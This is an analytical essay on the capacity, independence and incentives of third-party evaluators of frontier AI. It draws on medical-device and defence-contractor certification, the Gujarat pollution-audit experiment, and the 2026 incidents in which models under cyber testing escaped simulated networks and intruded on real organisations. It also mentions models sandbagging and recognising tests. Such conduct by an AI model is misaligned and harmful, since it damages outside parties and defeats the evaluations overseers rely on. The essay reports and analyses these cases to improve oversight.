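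Delays are easy to notice because a developer knows when it asked for an assessment and when the work began, and a regulator knows when the report was due. A developer that loses sales while it waits also has reason to complain in public. If the evaluator instead cuts a week of work, the developer gets its result sooner and may pay less. The people who bear the added risk were not party to the contract and have no fuller assessment to compare with the one that was done.

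A team that is short of time will probably still run its standard tests, since those are ready to use. It is more likely to skip following up on a strange result or trying a tenth time to get past a refusal. A reader can't easily notice these omissions, because the extra work was never on the list of tests. "We found no evidence of the capability" is equally accurate whether the search was thorough or hasty.

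The published pass rate can even improve. Take the earlier case in which 40% of developers comply and 95% of those pass, and suppose that shorter assessments raise the false-pass rate from 20% to 40%. The credibility of a certificate falls from 76% to 61%, while the share of developers that pass goes up from 50% to 62%. An outsider could easily mistake this for progress. (The doubling is an assumption. There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly false passes increase as assessments get shorter.)

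Better reporting would solve part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, its level of assurance and anything the auditor left out for lack of resources. They open one sample conclusion by stating that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used only ordinary query access. A reader could then see that an assessment had shrunk from six weeks to three, but not whether the team used the time well.

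### Medical devices in Europe

The EU has already tried to raise the standard of medical device certification while the number of certifiers was falling. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell in the EU. A 2017 regulation demanded more clinical evidence, brought more products under outside assessment, and made every notified body apply for designation again under stricter rules. Each assessment therefore took longer, and there were more to do, just as the existing bodies had to requalify.

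In the early 2010s, about 80 notified bodies worked under the previous rules. Regulators closed or restricted some of them after the PIP breast-implant scandal. When the new regulation began to apply in May 2021, only 20 bodies had been designated under it. By the end of 2022, there were 36.

The European Commission published the resulting figures in January 2023, when it proposed to extend the deadlines. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates from the old system would expire between January 2023 and May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. The notified bodies expected to have issued around 7,000 new certificates by May 2024, or roughly 260 a month. At that rate, replacing the old certificates one for one would have taken nearly seven years. This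 estimate is somewhat too high, because manufacturers were dropping some products and a new certificate may cover what several old ones did, but no plausible correction would have reduced it to the 16 months available.

In March 2023 the EU changed the law so that devices with old certificates could stay on the market until the end of 2027 for higher-risk classes, or the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones. The manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024, so it couldn't ignore the new rules during the extension.

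The queue grew because the notified bodies did not, or could not, shorten assessments enough to clear it. They had some reason to be careful, since their regulators had just shown that they were willing to close weak bodies. In August 2022, however, the group of national regulators that coordinates the system urged notified bodies to do parts of their audits remotely and to use evidence from assessments under the old rules. These are sensible ways to save time if the old evidence is good, but the EU had replaced the old rules because it no longer trusted them enough. The figures on applications and certificates can't show how much depth, if any, the assessments lost. Somebody would have had to repeat a sample of them to find out.

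The extension let hospitals keep buying the devices they needed, as intended, but it also meant that for several more years many of those devices would carry certificates that notified bodies had granted under the weaker rules.

### Cybersecurity certificates for US defence suppliers

The US Department of Defense had a much larger gap between certifiers and companies. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to verify that contractors protect sensitive government information. Level 1 requires only a yearly self-assessment. Level 2 requires contractors to meet 110 security controls and, every three years, either assess themselves or hire an authorised assessor organisation, depending on the contract. The Department itself assesses the few contractors at Level 3.

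The phased rollout began in November 2025. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned whether there would be enough assessors. Smith (2026) reports in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, and that there were 92 authorised assessor organisations in December 2025. Gotthelf (2026) reports in *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* that the Department had not documented what it would do if there were too few.

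If all 80,000 contractors needed an outside assessment every three years, the 92 organisations would have to complete almost 27,000 a year. That is about 290 each, or more than one every working day. If each organisation could manage 50 a year, which is only an assumption, demand would be nearly six times capacity. The queue would then keep growing, and the queue formula would not give an answer. The real ratio was probably lower, because some contractors may be allowed to assess themselves, but it would have to be much lower for the queue to be stable.

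New assessor organisations could enter only through a single accreditor, the Cyber AB, a nonprofit under contract to the Department. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that the Cyber AB had authorised 103 organisations by May 2026, 11 more than about five months earlier. At that pace, the number would take around four years to double. A second accreditor would have helped if the Cyber AB's own reviews were the slow step, but would have made little difference if the delay came from finding and training assessors. The totals don't show which it was. Host also quotes the head of OSIbeyond, a company that does not perform these assessments, who estimated that only about 1% of the contractors that needed Level 2 certification had it. This is one executive's guess, but it suggests the programme still had far to go six months before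 its next phase.

That phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have made outside assessments much more common. On July 13 the Department suspended it and began a 60-day review. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Department cited both prohibitive costs and the shortage of assessors. The two are hard to separate, since scarce assessors can charge more. The owner of a five-person company later told Congress that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the outside assessment and any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. More assessors might have lowered the price of the assessment, but not the cost of the repairs.

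The pause continued after the review ended. A September 3 memo instructed contracting officers to remove the third-party assessment requirement but keep the self-assessments and the underlying security duties. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) explains that the Department is relying on those self-assessments and some government checks in the meantime. A reform task force set out short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but on November 18 the phase was still on hold and small contractors were still asking Congress for changes.

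Not every buyer has followed the government. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors, the large companies that hire smaller suppliers, said they were relaxing the outside-assessment requirement for those suppliers, and 39.5% were still deciding. Redspin, which ran the survey, is in the assessment business, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to respond. Even so, assessors seem to have kept much of their work. The pause could still make the next shortage worse. A firm that hired and trained people for November 2026 has learned that demand may disappear four months before it is due, and it will probably be slower to hire next time.

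In both the device and the defence cases, governments relaxed the requirement when certifiers could not keep up. They could relax the AI rules too, and the EU's code already has an exception for developers that find no qualified evaluator. But CMMC had hundreds of contractors for every assessor organisation, whereas frontier AI has perhaps as many evaluators as developers. Frontier evaluators lack capacity because each assessment is so large and developers keep releasing new models. CMMC would be a better comparison if outside audits spread to the thousands of companies that only deploy AI.

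### Assessing by risk

The most direct way to save specialists' time is to spend less of it on models that are unlikely to be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues suggest that ordinary query access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest partial access to a model's internal workings when its capabilities jump significantly, and full access when there is a step-change.

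This works surprisingly well in the queue example. Suppose the three developers with the riskiest models get the full six weeks and the other seven get two weeks each. The team then has 32 weeks of work a year instead of 60. Under a more general version of the queue formula, the average wait is about 7 weeks, compared with 25 weeks if every developer gets 4.4 weeks, and assessments of the three riskiest models lose no depth.

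The other seven get an assessment that will mostly catch obvious faults. That may be acceptable if they are the safer ones, but someone has to decide this before the assessment that would show it. A developer that wants a quick release has an incentive to call its new model a minor update. An evaluator could run a short set of tests first and decide from the results, though this would use up some of the time saved. Letting the developer choose its own category would be riskier.

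Risk grading can also exempt some companies altogether. At a November hearing covered by MeriTalk, a witness said the CMMC task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies subject to CMMC costs. Contractors now sometimes have to protect a whole package of documents because nobody has specified which pages are sensitive. In AI rules, a clear definition of "frontier developer" could similarly reduce the number of companies that need assessment, without requiring more evaluators.

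### Using one audit for several regulators

A developer that faces similar rules in several places could go through one audit and send the report to every regulator. Medical device regulators already do something like this. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The Pentagon is moving the same way on contractors' accounting. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*, a memo of September 2026 directs officials to accept an independent accounting firm's certification instead of having the Department do a separate review.

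Sharing one audit among regulators saves time for both the auditors and the developer, and it is probably the easiest way to save time where the rules are nearly the same. Where the rules differ more, the shared audit has to cover everything any of the regulators requires, so it will take longer than each audit it replaces. For instance, an audit for both Illinois and the White House Accord would have to examine the published framework as well as the monitoring.

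Regulators that share one audit also give up a second chance to find mistakes. If two auditors each passed 20% of non-compliant developers and their errors were unrelated, only 4% would pass both audits, compared with 20% for a single shared audit. Real auditors tend to miss the same things, especially if they learned the same methods, so the actual loss would be smaller. It would be smaller still if one of the regulators spent part of the savings on repeating a few audits.

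### Training more people

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for individual auditors and audit organisations, with a basic tier and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. They see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a promising source of recruits, because many already have the technical skills and would benefit from the income. People without accreditation could do limited technical work on an audit team and learn on the job.

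Training is the only remedy here that adds experienced people over several years. At first, though, it reduces capacity, because the specialists have to do the teaching. If the team in the example has seven requests a year and spends a tenth of its time on trainees, its capacity falls from 8.7 assessments a year to 7.8, and the average wait rises from 25 weeks to 58. A team already close to its limit has a strong reason to put off training, even when training would leave everyone better off in the long run. Philanthropic or public money could pay for the lost time, but it would work best if it came before the team ran out of spare capacity.

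Quality may also suffer for a while. A novice can run a test correctly and still not notice that the model is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues expect large professional firms to work alongside specialists and warn that this arrangement can blur who is accountable. For example, the firm and the specialist may each assume that the other has checked the records when neither has.

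Governments could train their own staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They describe this estimate as only a first approximation, and add that private auditors would still be necessary if the volume of audits were high. A government that hired on that scale in the next year or two would have to recruit many of its people from the private evaluators, which would mostly shift the shortage to them.

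### Automating the tests

Software can run thousands of test questions overnight and repeat them after every update. It is therefore well suited to detecting when a model has changed so much that an old assessment no longer applies, which people do badly. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring of this kind between the deeper reviews. According to SC Media, the Pentagon's chief information officer similarly wants CMMC to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time.

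An automated test finds only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. People who probe a model without a script find others, and Brundage and colleagues consider such work essential for discovering them. A fixed set of tests also loses its value if developers see the questions and train on them, deliberately or not. A model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Evaluators can keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, but writing good new questions requires the specialists whose time automation was supposed to save.

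Automation would probably reduce the audit firms' workload more than the frontier evaluators'. A program can easily check every week that a company's access controls are still in place. But for the hardest questions about a frontier model, such as whether it is hiding its capabilities, a specialist still has to decide what the program should look for and whether to trust the result.

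## Who pays the certifier, and when honesty costs it a client

A certifier with enough skilled staff and time may still pass a developer that should fail, because failing the developer can mean losing the client. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, reports a concern that developers will avoid rigorous auditors and hire superficial ones.

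An evaluator can shade a report, meaning make it more favourable than the evidence supports, without being bribed. If it finds something odd in the last week of a project, it can describe the finding as a serious warning or as a question for future research, and both descriptions may be defensible. If the developer will soon decide whether to invite the evaluator back, it would be surprising if that never affected the wording.

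### Fees, and evaluators that refuse them

Developers hire their own auditors under both the Illinois law and the White House Accord. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the result, and so does AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight evaluators and research groups founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule important but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect its next contract to depend on a favourable finding.

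Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid getting much of their income from any one client. In other sectors the usual limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay under 15%. Illinois law probably covers only five to ten developers, so an evaluator with no other clients would have to audit most or all of them to count as independent. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. A large accounting firm could easily meet the usual limit because it has many clients outside AI.

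METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models and free computing credits. Donations fund its work, and it has raised enough not to need any developer's money.

Most evaluators would find this hard to copy. Brundage and colleagues report that the field generally depends on both philanthropy and payments from developers. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donors could probably pay for annual audits of ten frontier developers, but they are unlikely to pay for audits of thousands of companies that deploy other people's models.

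### Advice sold to the same client

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Because of the consulting, Andersen was auditing work it had helped design, and an auditor who upset Enron's managers risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee.

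Goodfire's work at OpenAI could lead to a milder form of this problem. According to thezvi, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro adds that Goodfire will publish its findings. But if OpenAI adopts Goodfire's suggestions, Goodfire will be a poor choice to judge the resulting model. And if OpenAI might later buy the platform, Goodfire has a commercial reason to please OpenAI. Accenture, which evaluates models for Anthropic, is mainly a consulting company. If it earns money by helping businesses adopt the same models, a harsh verdict could hurt its sales.

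Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from their other services. This is hard because a developer told about a fault will naturally ask how to repair it, and the evaluator is often the best person to ask. A workable rule might let evaluators explain a fault in as much detail as the developer wants but leave the design of the repair to someone else.

### Access that a developer can refuse

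An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to test unreleased models or read internal documents. If the developer withdraws that permission, the evaluator loses its research material and possibly its donors' interest. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may implicitly pressure evaluators to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access.

Contracts can protect an evaluator while the work lasts. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

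These are fairly good terms, since a reader would at least know that something was missing. But the project lasts only four months, and a contract that forbids OpenAI to suppress an unfavourable finding doesn't oblige it to invite Apollo back.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties. OpenAI may have had good reasons to fire them, but if employees think that speaking frankly could get them fired, evaluators will learn less from the interviews provided for in their contracts.

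### Former colleagues and shared donors

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of specialists, so people move between them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces some of these links through the organisations' own websites. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. A proposal he co-wrote with Brundage and colleagues lists him at AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard.

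These links make it difficult to get a second opinion from people who have no connection with those who gave the first, but they don't prove that anyone's judgment is biased. A person who left a developer after a quarrel may well be harder on it than a stranger would be.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't deal with evaluators' fear of losing future access and lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example of what he thinks could meet the standard, he invents a man who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and receives a lucrative job offer from his sister while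 evaluating her company.

The case is extreme, but a real evaluator could easily face one part of it. The pending job offer looks like the easiest gap to close, because a ban on job talks during an evaluation would not exclude anyone from the small pool of specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where long cooling-off periods would be too restrictive, recent employees of developers could do narrow technical tasks on an audit led by someone else. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. A blanket ban on shareholding would be hard on former employees of private companies, who often can't sell their shares quickly.

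It isn't obvious which way donors would push an evaluator. Bak-Coleman writes that many of these organisations grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the movement. A donor who fears AI might welcome an alarming report, while a donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring one, and the same person can be both. An alarmist evaluator would fail too many developers, which is unfair to them but does little damage to the credibility of the certificates it does issue. Donors' undisclosed shareholdings are therefore the greater danger to someone who relies on a certificate.

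### Why a certifier with many clients has more to lose

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that how far one can trust an audit firm depends partly on how many clients it has. The first audit of a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Later audits are cheaper, and since a new auditor would have to learn everything again, the existing one can charge somewhat more than the work costs it. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client leaves, which gives the client some power over the auditor.

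But the auditor also earns a surplus from each of its other clients. If they learn that it lied for one client, some or all of them may leave, because an opinion from a discredited auditor is worth little to them. An auditor with more clients therefore has more surplus to lose if someone catches it lying, but gains no more from pleasing any one of them.

Some evidence from accounting is consistent with this. Earlier studies that Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) summarise found that larger audit offices were more likely to issue going-concern reports, which warn that a client may not survive and which clients dislike. Auditors also reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the office. Dependence on fees would by itself predict the opposite. Auditors may be more careful with large clients because those clients' failures attract more lawsuits and publicity. These are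 correlations, and large offices may differ from small ones in many other ways.

### A condition for honest reporting

A little algebra shows how many clients a certifier needs for DeAngelo's argument to hold. The model and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real certifier.

Suppose a certifier has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and one of them deserves to fail. If the certifier reports honestly, it loses that client with probability *s*, so honesty costs it *s* fees on average. If it shades the report, it keeps the client, but with probability *p* someone finds out and the certifier loses a share *f* of its revenue. Its revenue is *n* fees, so shading costs it *p* × *f* × *n* fees on average. Honesty pays when shading costs more:

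*p* × *f* > *s* / *n*

The table gives the lowest chance of discovery at which the two choices cost the same, assuming that half of the developers that fail will leave (*s* = 0.5).

| Clients | If discovery costs all revenue (*f* = 1) | If discovery costs a fifth of revenue (*f* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not possible |
| 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% |
| 50 | 1% | 5% |

For an evaluator with 50 clients, even a small chance of discovery makes honesty the better choice. With five clients, which is closer to what a specialist evaluator has today, the chance has to be ten times higher. Hardly anyone now repeats a frontier evaluation, so an evaluator that slanted its report would mainly have to fear a leak or an accident that exposed the fault.

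As the number of developers grows, a certifier therefore has more reason to be honest, but thorough work becomes harder. With 50 clients, the single team in the earlier queue example would have almost no reason to lie about its findings, but it would find little because it would have only about a week for each client.

The benefit of growth also depends on whether checking grows with it. Suppose a supervisor repeats a fixed number of randomly chosen assessments each year and always detects shading in those it repeats. The chance of discovering a shaded report is then the number of repeats divided by *n*. Doubling *n* doubles what the certifier would lose if caught but halves its chance of being caught, so the two effects cancel. With *f* at 0.2, the supervisor needs more than 2.5 repeats a year to deter a single shaded report, whether the certifier has five clients or 50.

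A certifier can profit from shading reports for every client that deserves to fail, even when shading a single report would lose it money. Suppose it has 50 clients, 20 of which deserve to fail. Each shaded report gains it half a fee and has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery loses it a fifth of its revenue, or ten fees. Shading one report therefore loses one fee on average, which is more than the half fee gained. Shading all 20 gains ten fees. The chance that at least one is discovered is 88%, but the loss is still ten fees, so the average loss is only 8.8 fees. This assumes that 20 discoveries do no more damage than one, which probably understates the certifier's loss. To deter general leniency, the penalty has to grow with the number of shaded reports.

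The Andersen case shows another weakness in the model. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion, and after the scandal Andersen lost almost all its business. By the formula, a chance of discovery of about 0.3% should have kept it honest. But Enron mattered more than Andersen's other clients to the people who handled its account. A partner whose career depends on one client may in effect have an *n* of 1, even at a firm with thousands of clients.

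The model leaves out several other things:

- Certifiers also save money when they skip work. If fabricating a result is cheaper than measuring it, the penalty has to outweigh this saving as well as the value of the client.
- Some clients want a strict certifier, because customers trust its certificates more. For them, *s* could even be negative.
- Discovery may come years later, when the people responsible have moved on.
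- Most of the specialist evaluators are nonprofits, and many of their staff took the job because they worry about AI. They may report honestly when it doesn't pay.
- An honest certifier can simply be wrong.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors got clients and were paid, then measured whether the auditors told the truth.

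Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

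All sides nevertheless thought the scheme worked badly. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 factories in two regions that turned out to be subject to the scheme. A random half stayed in the usual system. The others entered a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

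- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
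- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at factories in the usual system, where auditors had no reason to expect them.

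#### False reports

In the usual system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without standing out.

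We can use the results for all pollutants together to estimate a false-pass rate and a credibility, in the sense of the earlier formula. These estimates apply to single pollutant readings rather than whole factories, and they assume that the back-checks were correct and that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
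| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False-pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Credibility of a passing reading | 66% | 92% |

A passing report raised the probability that a reading was really within the limit from 56% to 66% in the usual system, and from 62% to 92% under the reform. False reports became about 80% less common, but auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of suspended-particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

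Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself to test whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. Auditors who were filing false reports for some factories were reporting much more truthfully on others. This is the most useful finding for AI, because it suggests that reform doesn't require finding better auditors.

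#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a moderate effect, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the limits were both too small to distinguish from chance.

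The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because a truthful report was dangerous only to factories far above the limit. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per factory and brings about $7,300 in benefits. They call these figures far from definitive.

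#### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each change mattered, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone, and the honesty condition helps explain why.

Random assignment reduces *s* to zero, since a factory can't drop an auditor that reports a violation. But the factory can still offer a bribe, and inventing readings is cheaper than taking them, so someone has to check the auditor's work. Back-checks raise *p*, but if factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Higher pay gives an auditor more to lose, but an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money. In this case the higher pay may not have increased auditors' profits much, because the extra measurements cost an estimated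 26,000 rupees per audit and the extra pay was only 21,000.

There is some separate evidence for incentive pay because it began a year after the other components. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay started, which suggests that auditors had become more candid. But this compares one year with another rather than two random groups, so another change at the same time could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence for back-checks. In the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their factories had recently received one of the late, unannounced visits.

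The experiment lasted two years. Over a longer period, as Duflo and colleagues note, auditors and back-checkers might start to collude.

### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

Random assignment needs several certifiers that can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure wastewater. Frontier AI has perhaps ten specialist evaluators, and for some risks only one or two. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from choosing the friendlier of two evaluators, but it can't help where there is only one. It looks more practical for the lead auditor, which could come from a much larger group of audit firms and then bring in whichever specialists were available.

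Developers would probably ask for a right to reject an evaluator, for instance one that had weak security or also worked for a competitor. Those are fair objections, but an unrestricted veto would let every developer reject the strictest evaluator, which would then lose work for being strict, much as it does now. An outside body could decide whether an objection was reasonable.

Learning how a developer trains and monitors its models also takes much longer than finding a factory's outlet pipe. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client. During a three-year assignment, for example, the evaluator could use what it had learned without having to please the developer to keep the assignment.

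Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later and expect a similar number, but a second evaluator may find that the developer has updated the model, or may fail to repeat a result because the first evaluator was better at getting round the model's refusals. Developers could keep a frozen copy of each model they submit, and evaluators could save complete records of their tests. A second team could then rerun the standard tests and re-score the saved answers, but it couldn't easily tell whether the first team had missed a test it should have run. If pay depended on agreement with the back-check, evaluators would have a reason to favour easily repeated tests over the exploratory work that finds unfamiliar dangers.

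Someone would also have to do the back-checks. The engineering colleges that did them in Gujarat were experienced and didn't compete with the auditors for clients. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are probably the closest equivalent for AI, but they have other work planned for their specialists.

Pooled payment would be easier. Brundage and colleagues list several possible funding sources, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, insurers, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. The sums are not large. If ten developers each had the minimum revenue covered by the Illinois law, their combined revenue would be $5 billion. A 0.2% levy would raise $10 million a year, roughly enough to give each developer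 an audit at the second of the four assurance levels.

Someone would still have to collect and distribute the money. If an industry association ran the fund, developers could jointly pressure an evaluator that none of them could dismiss alone. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate results, since they pay when they underestimate a risk, but they can also protect themselves by excluding the worst accidents from the policy. A regulator would be the most obvious choice, and it could require payment. Under a voluntary scheme like the White House Accord, a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could stop paying.

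## When many developers depend on one certifier

An evaluator that works for most of an industry has a lot to lose by lying, but it can still make honest mistakes, and a mistake in its standard tests can affect every client. It may also be hard to remove, because its clients have no alternative. In the summer of 2026, four of the biggest AI developers had trouble with tests run by the same company.

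### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, says it has about 35 employees and cites an executive at another start-up who considers it one of the few organisations able to do such testing at the highest level. In a typical test, a model must break into a made-up company's simulated network. In some tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, the simulation was unintentionally connected to the internet, and a few of the models got into the systems of real organisations.

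The public learned of this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April and May | Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, Google's from May |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews old test runs, stops its cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations affected |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
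| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms three intrusions after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

The July dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI (2026). A different failure, in which OpenAI's models escaped from one of OpenAI's own test environments and broke into Hugging Face, prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past runs. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

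This was mainly a failure of governance. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, Irregular's environment gave them access anyway, and neither company checked. Anthropic thinks both could have reduced the risk by testing the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the runs. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to question the set-up, but someone could have checked the connections before that period began.

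Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to one underlying issue, a single evaluation scenario in which the made-up company happened to share its name with a real website. It describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, however, reported three incidents in three different scenarios. Both accounts could be right if Irregular meant only the incident with the shared name, but then its explanation doesn't cover the other two. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that a shared cause is not the same as a single incident. The cause matters for the repair because an open connection, unlike an unlucky name, could affect any scenario that uses the same system.

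The developers' accounts differ too. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July. That fits the cases of OpenAI, Meta and Google, but Anthropic says it found the incidents itself and told Irregular.

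Google and Anthropic also disagreed about what deserves disclosure. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because its model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. One of Anthropic's three models had also stopped by itself, but Anthropic published the case anyway and wrote that even this model had gone further than it should have.

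Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. If each developer's report concerned different organisations, there were eight victims. If the real company with the unlucky name was the same one in all four reports, there may have been only five. Google declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini involved. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on August 7 to say whether the fault had affected other clients.

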